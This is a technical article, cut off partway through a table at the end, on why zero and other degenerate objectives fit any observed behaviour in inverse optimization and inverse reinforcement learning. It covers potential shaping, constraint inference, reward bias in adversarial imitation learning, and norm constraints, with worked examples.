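# Trivial and degenerate objectives in inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning

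## Inferring an objective from behaviour, and why zero always fits

Inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning are two families of methods for inferring a decision-maker's objective from its behaviour. Ordinary optimization starts with an objective, such as minimizing the cost of a delivery route, and computes the best decision. The inverse methods start with the decision, such as the route an experienced driver took, and look for an objective under which no other route would have been better. An objective that assigns every route a cost of zero always meets this condition, because no route is then better than any other. This zero objective fits any behaviour, but it can't predict behaviour because it makes every choice optimal. It is still a correct answer to the inverse problem unless the analyst rules it out.

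The *forward problem* is the optimization or planning problem that the analyst assumes the decision-maker solves. Its *objective* is a cost to minimize in inverse optimization and a reward to maximize in inverse reinforcement learning. A *demonstration* is an observed decision, or an observed sequence of states and actions. An objective is *degenerate* if every feasible choice is optimal under it. Zero is the most obvious degenerate objective, but there are others.

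The question appeared early in control theory. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a control law, a fixed rule that turns the state of a machine into a control signal, and sought every performance index for which that law is optimal. In operations research, an early version concerned road traffic. Planners estimate what each stretch of road costs a driver in time or money, but drivers often judge this differently, and their routes are evidence of the difference. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, therefore looked for the smallest change to the planners' estimates that makes the observed routes shortest. They also had earthquakes in mind, because a seismic wave arrives by the fastest path, so arrival times carry information about how quickly each block of rock transmits it. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for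 Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the question for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. One of his reasons, as Arora and Doshi (2018) recount in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, was that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than the behaviour it produced, since a slight change in the environment can spoil a copied behaviour but leave the goal intact. The literatures on inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning then developed side by side, with what Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in their review *Inverse Optimization*, call "limited cross-pollination" between them.

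### Costs to minimize

In inverse optimization, the forward problem is to choose an option x from a known feasible set to minimize a cost. The analyst knows the form of the cost but not its parameters θ. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, write the cost as θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of numbers describing the option, called its *features*, and θ gives the weight on each feature. For a delivery route, the features might be distance, tolls and driving time. (The paper also lets the features depend on an outside signal, such as the day's customer orders, but this does not affect what follows.) The cost must be linear in θ but need not be linear in x, so this form also covers quadratic costs if the features include products of the components of x.

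A demonstration x̂ is optimal when it costs no more than anything else the decision-maker could have chosen:

θ·(φ(x̂) − φ(x)) ≤ 0 for every feasible x.

Each alternative gives one inequality. The *consistent set*, which Chan and colleagues call the inverse-feasible set, contains every θ that satisfies all the inequalities.

Suppose a decision-maker minimizes θ1·x1 + θ2·x2 over three options with features (x1, x2), A = (0,0), B = (1,0) and C = (1,2), and picks A. The objective at A must be no greater than at B, which gives θ1 ≥ 0, and no greater than at C, which gives θ1 + 2θ2 ≥ 0. In the (θ1, θ2) plane, these inequalities define a wedge with its tip at the origin, between the rays through (0,1) and (2,−1). The wedge spans about 117 degrees, so nearly a third of all possible directions for θ are consistent with the choice. Some of them have a negative θ2, which means the decision-maker likes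 the second feature but dislikes the first enough that C is no better than A.

| θ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Optimal options | Consistent with picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 | A | yes |
| (3, −1) | 0 | 3 | 1 | A | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | A, B | yes |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | A, C | yes |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | B | no |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C | yes |

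On the edges of the wedge A ties with one of its rivals. At the tip it ties with both.

With three options, the analyst can write out every inequality. A continuous feasible set gives infinitely many, so the literature uses a more compact test of optimality. For linear programs, where the feasible set is everything satisfying Gx ≥ h for a known matrix G and vector h, Chan and colleagues describe a test that Ahuja and Orlin used in 2001: x̂ is optimal exactly when θ is a sum, with nonnegative weights, of the rows of G whose constraints hold with equality at x̂. In the example, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle. A linear cost over a triangle always has a minimum at a corner, so A stays optimal for the same θ if the decision-maker may choose any point of the triangle. The two sides that meet at A come from the constraints x2 ≥ 0, with row (0,1), and 2x1 − x2 ≥ 0, with row (2,−1). These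 rows give the two rays that border the wedge. Setting both weights to zero gives θ = 0, so the trivial answer also passes the compact test.

### Rewards to maximize

Inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, in which each action affects later situations. Its forward problem is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and the action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect the probabilities for action a in a matrix P_a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The *reward* R(s) is the payoff attached to state s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that later rewards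 count for less. A *policy* π assigns an action to every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher expected sum of discounted rewards from any starting state. The inverse problem is to find R from a policy, or from some trajectories that it produced, when the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are known.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. The derivation is short, and Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts it from the observation that a policy is optimal exactly when no single-step deviation from it pays. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s under π. It equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever π leads next, or V = R + γP_πV, where P_π takes its row for each state from the matrix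 of the action that π chooses there. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, with I the identity matrix. Now compare π's action in a state with some other action a. The reward for the current state is the same either way, so only the expected value of the next state matters, and π passes the test if P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

with one inequality for each state.

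This condition looks more complicated than the one on costs, but it is linear in R, just as the earlier one was in θ, and again has only zero on the other side. The three-option example is a special case. Suppose a start state has three actions, leading to states A, B and C, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. Staying in A is worth R(A)/(1 − γ), and likewise for the others, so going to A is optimal when R(A) ≥ R(B) and R(A) ≥ R(C). If the reward of each of these states is minus the cost of the corresponding option, these inequalities become θ1 ≥ 0 and θ1 + 2θ2 ≥ 0, which define the same wedge as before.

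### Why zero is in every consistent set

If some θ satisfies the inequalities, so does αθ for every α ≥ 0, and so does the sum of any two solutions. The solutions therefore form a convex cone, which contains the zero vector because α can be 0. This holds whatever the decision-maker chose. If it had picked B, the consistent set would have been the wedge between (0,1) and (−1,0); if it had picked C, the wedge between (−1,0) and (2,−1). Together the three wedges cover the plane, and the origin is the only point in all three.

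When α is greater than zero, the same property is called *scale invariance*, meaning that multiplying an objective by a positive number leaves the optimal choices unchanged. The vectors (1,1) and (10,10) both rank A first, B next and C last. Amin and Singh compare the difference to counting an agent's reward in dollars or in cents. An analyst can therefore infer the direction of θ from choices but not its length, which does no harm if the analyst only wants to predict choices. The zero vector, however, has no direction. As (1,1) is scaled down towards the origin, it still predicts A at every positive length, but at the origin it no longer predicts any particular choice.

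More demonstrations do not rule out zero. Suppose the same decision-maker, offered only B and C, chooses B. That adds the inequality θ2 ≥ 0, which narrows the wedge from 117 degrees to the 90 between (1,0) and (0,1), but its tip is still at zero. Amin and Singh point out that after any sequence of experiments, in any environments, the true reward and the zero reward are both still consistent with the agent's behaviour. They also bound rewards between a minimum and a maximum, but that only cuts off the far end of the cone, and zero remains as long as the range includes it.

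Amin and Singh also explain why no method could do better. An agent that cares about nothing may act in any way, including exactly as an agent with a goal would, so a method that always identified the indifferent agent would have to misidentify the purposeful one when their behaviour matched. They therefore define success so that a method may return any answer when the true reward is the same in every state, but must otherwise recover the reward up to scale and an added constant. This definition seems right, but it is a stipulation. The analyst has to assume that the demonstrator wants something, because no behaviour could establish it.

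### What a naive fit returns

Real demonstrators are often inconsistent, and then no nonzero objective may make all of their choices optimal. The usual response is to give up exact optimality and minimize some measure of misfit. One popular measure is the *suboptimality loss*, the amount by which the demonstrated choice is worse than the best available one under a candidate objective:

L(θ) = θ·φ(x̂) − min over feasible x of θ·φ(x).

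For a feasible demonstration, the loss L is never negative, and it is zero when x̂ is optimal. Chan and colleagues' definition of scale invariance requires that multiplying θ by α leave the optimal choices unchanged and multiply the optimal cost by α. Both terms of L then scale by α, so L(αθ) = αL(θ), and an optimizer can halve the loss by halving θ without changing any prediction. At θ = 0 the loss reaches its minimum of zero.

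Whether zero is the only minimizer depends on the data. When the decision-maker picks A once, the loss is the largest of 0, −θ1 and −θ1 − 2θ2. This is zero throughout the wedge where θ1 ≥ 0 and θ1 + 2θ2 ≥ 0, so a solver may return any point in that wedge, including the origin, depending on where it starts and how it breaks ties.

With noisy data, the problem is worse because zero can be the only minimizer. Suppose a decision-maker chooses ten times, picking A eight times and B and C once each. No nonzero θ makes all three options optimal. At θ = (1,0), the eight choices of A incur no loss and the choices of B and C each incur a loss of 1, so the average loss is 0.2. At θ = (0.1,0), which predicts the same choices, the average loss is 0.02. The unique minimum is at (0,0), where every option is optimal, so minimizing a loss meant to tolerate two stray choices also discards the information in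 the other eight.

Chan and colleagues also describe a relative version of the loss, which divides the cost of the demonstrated choice by the best available cost and subtracts one. The scale of θ cancels out of the ratio, so shrinking θ does not lower the loss. But at θ = 0 the ratio is zero divided by zero, and in the example it is undefined over the entire wedge, because A has zero cost under every θ.

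### Excluding and selecting

The two literatures describe the problem differently. Discussing linear models, Chan and colleagues assume in a parenthesis that the set of allowed parameters excludes zero, "preventing trivial solutions". Ng and Russell write in their abstract that "a key issue is degeneracy", meaning that "a large set of reward functions" would each make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Chan and colleagues are addressing one useless member of the consistent set, while Ng and Russell are addressing the set's size. Removing the origin from the wedge in the example eliminates the useless answer but leaves 117 degrees of other answers.

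A fix must therefore exclude degenerate objectives and select among those that remain. These two tasks are easy to distinguish in a formulation by Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, which accepts any θ of length 1 in the consistent set. The length constraint excludes zero. As they remark, the formulation treats every remaining cost vector as equally good, and one could argue for "more principled ways" to choose. Most methods do both tasks in one step. Burton and Toint choose costs as close as possible to the planners' prior costs, and Ng and Russell favour rewards under which the observed policy clearly outperforms the alternatives.

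When a method excludes zero and selects among the remaining objectives in one step, an analyst can easily justify the whole method by the need to exclude zero. Excluding zero only requires assuming that the demonstrator cares about something, but selecting requires a reason to prefer one objective over another that fits equally well. For example, (1,1) and (3,−1) both explain why the demonstrator chose A, but the next best option is B under (1,1) and C under (3,−1), and the choice of A doesn't show which objective is right.

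More evidence can rule out some of the candidate objectives. Seeing the choice of B over C, for example, would have ruled out (3,−1). Amin and Singh prove that an analyst who can set the transition probabilities freely, and watch the agent act optimally under each setting, can recover any non-constant reward as fully as is theoretically possible from a small, logarithmic number of experiments. Most analysts can't run such experiments and have recordings of only one environment, so they must choose a rule for selecting among the objectives that fit the recordings.

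## Degenerate objectives that are not zero

Excluding the zero vector does not always exclude every degenerate objective. It does in the three-option example, because A, B and C have equal costs only when both weights in θ are zero. But if the analyst describes the same choice by giving each option its own cost, the objective is a list of three numbers, and (5, 5, 5) makes every option optimal just as (0, 0, 0) does. Many inverse optimization problems have no degenerate objective except zero, while an inverse reinforcement learning problem with a reward for each state and action has as many independent degenerate rewards as it has states.

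### Equality constraints

The additional degenerate costs come from equations that all feasible choices satisfy. Suppose that every feasible x satisfies Ex = f, for a known matrix E and vector f. Take any list of multipliers μ, one for each equation, and let the cost vector be θ = Eᵀμ. Then

θ·x = μ·(Ex) = μ·f,

which does not depend on x. When each of the three options has its own cost, a choice is a vector (xA, xB, xC) with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so xA + xB + xC = 1. The matrix E is the single row (1, 1, 1), and the degenerate costs are (μ, μ, μ).

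Combinations of the rows of E are the only degenerate linear costs, provided that E includes every linear equation that all feasible points satisfy. A degenerate cost vector gives any two feasible points the same cost, so it is perpendicular to the difference between them. These differences span all the directions d with Ed = 0, and only combinations of the rows of E are perpendicular to every such d. The degenerate costs therefore form a subspace whose dimension is the number of components of x minus the dimension of the feasible set. If the feasible set is full-dimensional, like a triangle in the plane, this subspace contains only zero.

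Chan and colleagues describe a compact optimality test that leads to the same subspace. In this test, θ must be a sum of nonnegative multiples of the constraint rows that hold with equality at the demonstration. An equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, and both hold with equality at every feasible point. Both can therefore have positive multipliers, and the difference between those multipliers can be any number, so Eᵀμ passes the test whatever the decision-maker did.

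Network flows are a common case, because they have one equation for every node. Suppose that one-way roads run from S to P, S to Q, P to Q, P to T and Q to T, and that a driver travels from S to T. At P and Q, as much traffic must leave as arrives. The multipliers attach a number to each junction, and the degenerate cost of a road is the number at its start minus the number at its end. With 10 at S, 7 at P, 4 at Q and 0 at T, the costs are:

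| Road | S–P | S–Q | P–Q | P–T | Q–T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

These costs look like plausible travel times in minutes, but all three routes from S to T cost 10. Checking trips between other junctions would not reveal the problem, because all routes from one junction to another cost the same amount, the difference between the junctions' numbers. Requiring every road to have a positive cost would reveal it if the network contained a circuit, because the differences around a circuit add up to zero and so cannot all be positive.

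Adding a degenerate cost to any consistent objective gives another consistent objective. For example, adding 5 to each of the costs (0, 1, 3) for A, B and C gives (5, 6, 8), and A is still the best option. The consistent set is still a cone, but it now contains whole lines, so it no longer comes to a point at the origin. A constraint on the length of θ removes the origin but leaves other points on those lines, such as (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which has length 1 but can't predict a choice because it gives all three options the same cost.

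### Rewards that every policy collects equally

In a Markov decision process, the equations come from how the agent moves between states. Let r(s,a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes a in s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ of a visit. The value of the policy is the sum of r(s,a)x(s,a) over all states and actions, so the rewards are the coefficients of a linear objective and the discounted visit counts are the decision variables. Chan and colleagues write the process as a linear program whose variables are the state values, and the visit counts are the variables of its dual.

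An agent can only act in a state as often as it arrives there. If μ0(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′, then every policy satisfies

Σₐ x(s,a) = μ0(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

for each state s. These are the flow equations of the process. Give each state a multiplier v(s), multiply its equation by v(s), and add the equations up. Collecting the terms that belong to each state and action shows that the reward

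r(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

gives every policy the value v·μ0. Here E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may follow s and a.

Adding a reward of this form to another reward is *potential shaping*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) credits Ng and colleagues (1999) with proving that it preserves the optimal policies of every Markov decision process. The 2023 paper uses the opposite sign, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and lets the reward depend on the actual next state. Writing the reward as r(s,a) requires averaging over next states, which ties it to the present transition probabilities. This matters if the analyst later uses the reward in another environment.

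Constant rewards belong to the same family. If v(s) = c/(1 − γ) in every state, then r(s,a) = c/(1 − γ) − γc/(1 − γ) = c. Other members of the family can appear to express preferences. In the decision process with the three options, let γ = 0.9 and set v to 0 at the start state, −10 at A, 0 at B and 10 at C. The reward for going to A is then 9, followed by −1 for every step spent there. The reward for going to C is −9, followed by 1 for every step spent there. Discounted to the start state, the later rewards total −9 at A and 9 at C, so all three options have a value of zero. An analyst who looked only at the rewards for staying in each state would conclude that the agent dislikes A and likes C.

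The only degenerate rewards on states and actions are those given by the shaping formula, r(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. If every policy is optimal from every state, all the actions in a state must have the same value, V(s), so r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = V(s) for each of them. This is the shaping formula with v = V. Different choices of v give different rewards. If two gave the same reward, their difference w would satisfy w(s) = γE[w(s′)] for every state and action, which is impossible for a nonzero w when γ is less than 1. The degenerate rewards therefore form a subspace with one dimension per state.

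If the reward depends only on the state, the shaping formula must give the same number for every action in a state, so E[v(s′)] must be the same for every action. A constant v always satisfies this condition, and other choices of v may too, depending on the environment. In the three-option process, v must be equal at A, B and C but can take any value at the start state. The degenerate rewards are therefore those with R(A) = R(B) = R(C) and any reward for the start state, which every policy collects once. If actions have no effect on the next state, every state-only reward is degenerate.

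Amin and Singh prove that positive scaling and adding a constant are the only changes to a state reward that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. To show that adding a constant preserves them, they substitute the constant into Ng and Russell's condition and find that the resulting vector equals γ times itself, so it must be zero. Other changes may also preserve the optimal policies in a single environment, but constants are the only state rewards that are degenerate in every environment.

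In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and argue that this reveals structure that earlier analyses missed. Dependence on the next state makes it possible to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 4 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 4 from the reward for the other leaves the expected reward unchanged. The reward for an impossible transition can be anything.

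The amount of degeneracy thus depends heavily on how the analyst describes the objective, even when the choice is the same. For the three options, with one action available in each of A, B and C, the count is:

| Description of the objective | Free numbers | Dimension of the degenerate subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on two features | 2 | 0 |
| A cost for each option | 3 | 1 |
| A reward for each state | 4 | 2 |
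| A reward for each state and action | 6 | 4 |
| A reward for each state, action and next state | 24 | 22 |

The two columns always differ by 2, because a choice among three options can depend only on the differences between their values, and two of those differences are independent. The richer descriptions add numbers that behaviour in this environment can't reveal.

### Running costs that depend only on the endpoints

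In control theory, the state x changes continuously at a rate f(x,u) that depends on the control u, and the objective is a running cost l(x,u) that accumulates over time. *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) gives a one-dimensional example of a degenerate running cost. The state and the control are both numbers between −1 and 1, and the control is the state's rate of change, so ẋ = u. Every trajectory must end at 0 but may take any amount of time. The running cost is −2xu.

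Since u = ẋ, the quantity −2xu is the rate of change of −x². Its integral over a trajectory is the starting value of x², because x ends at zero. A trajectory from x = 1 takes one unit of time at full speed and two at half speed, but its total cost is 1 in both cases. This is potential shaping without the discount, with v(x) = x², because the cost over any short interval is v at the beginning minus v at the end.

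The general test of optimality in the paper uses a function v(t,x) that bounds the remaining cost from below. A trajectory passes if v is zero at the permitted end states and the expression

l + ∂v/∂t + ∇v·f

is nonnegative everywhere and zero along the trajectory. If l and v make the expression zero everywhere, all feasible trajectories pass. To exclude such pairs, Pauwels and colleagues require a linear function of the whole expression, such as its integral over a box, to equal 1. Every degenerate pair gives zero and so fails. They note that earlier methods constrained l alone, which excludes l = 0 but need not exclude −2xu.

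This constraint excludes degenerate costs but does not select among the others. Adding a degenerate pair to a valid pair leaves the expression unchanged, so the analyst could still add −2xu to any cost that fits. Pauwels and colleagues therefore also penalize the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of l, which favours costs with few terms. They do this because they expect a physically meaningful cost to be simple, though the trajectories provide no evidence for this assumption.

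Rouot and Lasserre (2017) point out in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* that conserved quantities produce another kind of degenerate cost. If the dynamics force every trajectory to satisfy g(x,u) = 0, then g² is a running cost that is zero on all of them. For a point that can only move around the unit circle, (x1² + x2² − 1)² is such a cost. Rouot and Lasserre restrict their search to a sum of squares in the state plus a sum of squares in the control, and fix the total of the diagonal coefficients to exclude the zero cost. That form has no products of state and control, so it rules out −2xu. It still allows the circle cost, which is a square in the state alone, unless the analyst also keeps the polynomial's degree below four.

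Pauwels and colleagues also describe an objective with the opposite fault, overfitting. For a finite list of recorded states and controls (xᵢ, uᵢ), the objective is the product of the terms ‖x − xᵢ‖²‖u − uᵢ‖² over all i. It is never negative and is zero at every recorded point, so an objective built this way fits any recording perfectly. It is not degenerate, because it can be positive on other trajectories, but it is specific to the recorded sample and would change with a new one.

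### Constraints that vanish

Sometimes the analyst must also infer the constraints of the forward problem. An inferred constraint can be trivial in the same way as an objective. If all its coefficients are zero, it becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every point satisfies.

In *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, Chan and Kaw (2018) start from constraints aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ with known bᵢ and prior estimates of the coefficients aᵢ. They look for the smallest change to these coefficients that makes the demonstration optimal for some cost. An optimal point of a linear program with a nonzero cost lies on the boundary of the feasible set. The method therefore changes one constraint until it holds with equality at the demonstration, and uses that constraint's coefficients as the cost vector. To avoid a trivial answer, they require the multipliers on the constraints to sum to 1.

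In one of their examples, this requirement does not prevent a trivial answer. The demonstration is (2, 2), and the prior constraints are x1 ≥ −3, x2 ≥ −3, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 10. The point is inside the feasible region, and the third constraint needs the least change for its boundary to pass through the point. Its new coefficients must satisfy 2a1 + 2a2 = 0, and the closest such pair to the prior estimate (1, 1) is (0, 0). The method therefore returns the constraint 0 ≥ 0 and a cost vector of zero. The multipliers sum to 1, but the only positive one applies to the constraint 0 ≥ 0.

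Chan and Kaw show three ways to change the data so that the answer is no longer trivial, and each leads to a different objective:

| Change to the data | Constraint that becomes active at (2, 2) | Direction of the inferred cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the right-hand side of the third constraint from 0 to 0.1 | 0.025x1 + 0.025x2 ≥ 0.1 | (1, 1) |
| Raise its first prior coefficient from 1 to 1.1 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0, up to scale | (1, −1) |
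| Multiply the penalty for changing it by 10 | −0.25x1 − 1.25x2 ≥ −3 | (−1, −5) |

The decision-maker wants both quantities to be small in the first row and large in the last. If the small perturbation lowers the right-hand side to −0.1 instead of raising it to 0.1, the cost direction is (−1, −1), the reverse of the first row. All of these repairs remove the trivial answer, but the observed decision provides no reason to prefer one of them.

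A constraint can also vanish while the cost remains meaningful. In another example from Chan and Kaw, the point (2, 2) already lies on the boundary of x1 ≥ 2, which supplies the cost vector (1, 0), but it violates the prior constraint −x1 − x2 ≥ 0. The smallest change that makes the point feasible sets both coefficients of the violated constraint to zero, and the feasible region becomes unbounded. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because the constraint has to change regardless. Nonzero right-hand sides and nonzero prior coefficients are enough to prevent both failures. Chan and Kaw consider the condition on the right-hand sides strong and leave a better solution to future work.

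Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Multi-point Inverse Optimization of Constraint Parameters*, assume that the cost vector c is known and nonzero, and require the coefficients of each unknown constraint to have length 1 so that no constraint can vanish. But their proof that a solution always exists uses a nearly uninformative one, in which every unknown constraint is c·x ≥ c·x̂ after rescaling, where x̂ is the demonstration. This constraint rules out any choice with a lower cost than the demonstration, so the demonstration is optimal by construction. To get a more informative feasible region, they use several observations and a measure of which regions are preferable.

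### Constant rewards in tasks that end

The result that constant rewards are degenerate depends on the process continuing forever. In that case, summing the flow equations over all states shows that every policy's discounted visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a reward of c per step gives every policy a value of c/(1 − γ). If the task can end, and no reward is given afterward, the number of rewarded steps depends on the policy. Suppose one route to the goal takes 3 steps and another takes 5. Without discounting, a reward of +1 per step gives totals of 3 and 5, so the long route is better, while a reward of −1 gives −3 and −5, so the short one is better. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With γ = 0.9 and +1 per step, the totals are about 2.7 and 4.1.

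Skalse and colleagues account for this in their definition of potential shaping by requiring the potential to be zero in terminal states. A nonzero constant reward c in a continuing task requires v = c/(1 − γ) in every state, which cannot hold if there is a terminal state with v = 0.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found that this affected adversarial imitation learning, a widely used family of methods. These methods train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to estimate the probability D(s,a) that a state and action came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner receives a higher reward for actions that look more like the expert's. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. The usual implementations give no reward after an episode ends, so the first formula acts as a bonus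 for surviving and the second as a penalty for every step.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. For each action, an ideal discriminator outputs D, the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the learner's frequencies. Half of the steps on either path go from 1 to 2, so D = 1/2 for that step. The step to the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D = 0 for that step. If the reward is −log(1 − D), using base-10 logarithms, these steps have rewards of about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the return is about 0.77 for the expert's path and 1.06 for the path with the loop. The learner therefore gets a higher return by delaying, even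 though the discriminator is ideal and the step back has no reward.

To correct this, Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. Adding a constant c to every reward, including that one, again changes every trajectory's return by c/(1 − γ). They report that handling the end of the episode this way greatly improved performance in tests on simulated locomotion tasks and on robotic tasks with human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. Their algorithm also needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment, but that reduction came from reusing old experience.

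The sign of the reward can also make an imitation method appear to succeed when it has learned nothing from the expert. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, fixed the discriminator at D = 0.5, so that the reward, log D, was the same negative number at every step. In simple grid worlds where episodes ended only at the goal, the agent still learned to complete the task, because that stopped the penalties. Kostrikov and colleagues also observed that log D can give good results without any expert trajectories. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, therefore includes two tasks that differ only in the sign of a constant reward. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third and end the episode. An algorithm with a bias towards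 ending early does well when every reward is −1 and badly when every reward is +1, so good results on only one of the tasks are weak evidence of learning.

Jena and colleagues also found a limit to the absorbing-state correction. In three of their five grid worlds, an episode could end in failure as well as success, for example by touching lava or opening the wrong door. Both the corrected method and the one with log D learned suboptimal behaviour in these three. They argue that this is probably because successes and failures lead to the same absorbing state, so a large learned reward for that state applies to failures too.

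They recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign and did better in those three worlds. Their theoretical argument for it assumes a discriminator that always gives the expert's action a positive reward and every other action an equal negative one. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticized the same formula because the discriminator can easily recognize the learner's actions early in training, so most rewards are negative and the learner tends to end the episode early. This criticism is compatible with the theoretical argument, which assumes an ideal discriminator, but it means the formula is neutral only if training gets past this early stage.

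### Demonstrators who are indifferent

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal behavior in Amin and Singh's analysis because their processes never end. They replace equivalent state rewards with one standard version, scaled so that the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). All constant rewards become zero. An analyst can apply this to a task that ends, but only by counting the finished state as a state with its own reward. A reward of −1 per step and 0 after the end then becomes 0 and 1, while +1 per step and 0 after the end becomes 1 and 0. If the analyst leaves out the finished state, both rewards become zero, and the analyst can no longer distinguish a reward that favors finishing from one that favors continuing.

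Even with the right standard version, no method is guaranteed to recognize an agent whose reward is zero, because such an agent may behave exactly like one with a goal. The same applies to the shaping rewards and the path-independent costs, which also permit any behaviour. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity and the ambiguity of scale *representational*. They distinguish these from *experimental* ambiguity, which an observer can reduce by watching the agent in other environments.

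The argument rules out a guarantee, but an analyst can still judge how likely indifference is by assuming how an indifferent agent behaves. If such an agent picked uniformly at random among A, B and C, it would have only about a 0.3% chance of choosing A at least eight times out of ten. But an indifferent agent might instead always take the first option listed. If that option were A, even ten choices of A out of ten would be no evidence of a preference.

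## Norm constraints

The most common way to exclude the zero objective in inverse optimization is to require θ to have length 1, written ‖θ‖ = 1. Several norms can serve as the length. The 2-norm is ordinary geometric length, the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the components, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute value. For the vector (2, −1), the 2-norm is about 2.24, the 1-norm is 3 and the ∞-norm is 2.

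Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, call this normalization non-restrictive because of scale invariance, and Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues justify it for the same reason. The argument holds if some nonzero θ makes every demonstration optimal, because every positive multiple of θ then also has zero loss and the norm constraint only selects one of them. With noisy data, there may be no such θ. The analyst must then compare positive losses in different directions, and the loss in each direction grows in proportion to the length of θ.

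Suppose the decision-maker in the three-option example chooses 100 times, picking A 79 times, B 15 times and C 6 times. Under θ = (0, 1), A and B tie at a cost of 0 and C has a cost of 2, so the average loss is 0.06 × 2 = 0.12. Under θ = (2, −1), A and C tie at 0 and B has a cost of 2, so the average loss is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. The decision-maker dislikes the second feature under (0, 1) but likes it under (2, −1). Which objective fits better depends on the norm used to scale them.

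### Why the norm must equal 1

An upper bound, ‖θ‖ ≤ 1, would be easier to compute with, but it allows θ = 0, and the suboptimality loss still falls as θ shrinks toward zero.

The equality stops the shrinking but makes the problem nonconvex. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, but (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both have length 1 and their midpoint is zero. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this can go wrong. The decision-maker chooses a point whose coordinates both lie between 1 and 7, and the data are (2, 2.5) and (6, 2.25). Fitted alone, the first point suggests that the decision-maker wants to minimize x1, and the second that it wants to maximize x1. Both inferred cost vectors have length 1, but their average is zero. A cost that favours small values of x2 would fit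 the two points together much better.

Nonconvexity also means that a search can stop at a bad answer. On the unit circle, the loss in the noisy example has three local minima:

| Direction of θ | Average loss at 2-norm 1 | Optimal options |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.12 | A, B |
| (2, −1) | 0.134 | A, C |
| (−1, 0) | 0.79 | B, C |

A method that moves along the circle only while the loss falls could stop at (−1, 0). That point makes A the worst option, even though the decision-maker chose A 79 times out of 100.

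No convex constraint can replace the sphere without further assumptions. A convex set that leaves out the origin lies on one side of some line or plane through the origin, so it also leaves out half of all directions. To use such a set, the analyst must already know something about the signs of the weights. For example, if every weight is nonnegative, the 1-norm is the sum of the weights, and fixing that sum is a convex constraint.

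### One program for each facet

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues recommend the ∞-norm when the analyst has no such knowledge. The points with an ∞-norm of 1 form the surface of a hypercube, which is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. This surface is not convex, but each of its flat faces, or *facets*, is. On a facet, one component of θ is fixed at 1 or −1 and the others range between −1 and 1, so there are 2n facets when θ has n components. The analyst minimizes the loss on each facet separately and keeps the best result.

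For the noisy example this takes four small problems, one for each edge of the square:

| Edge | Best θ on the edge | Average loss |
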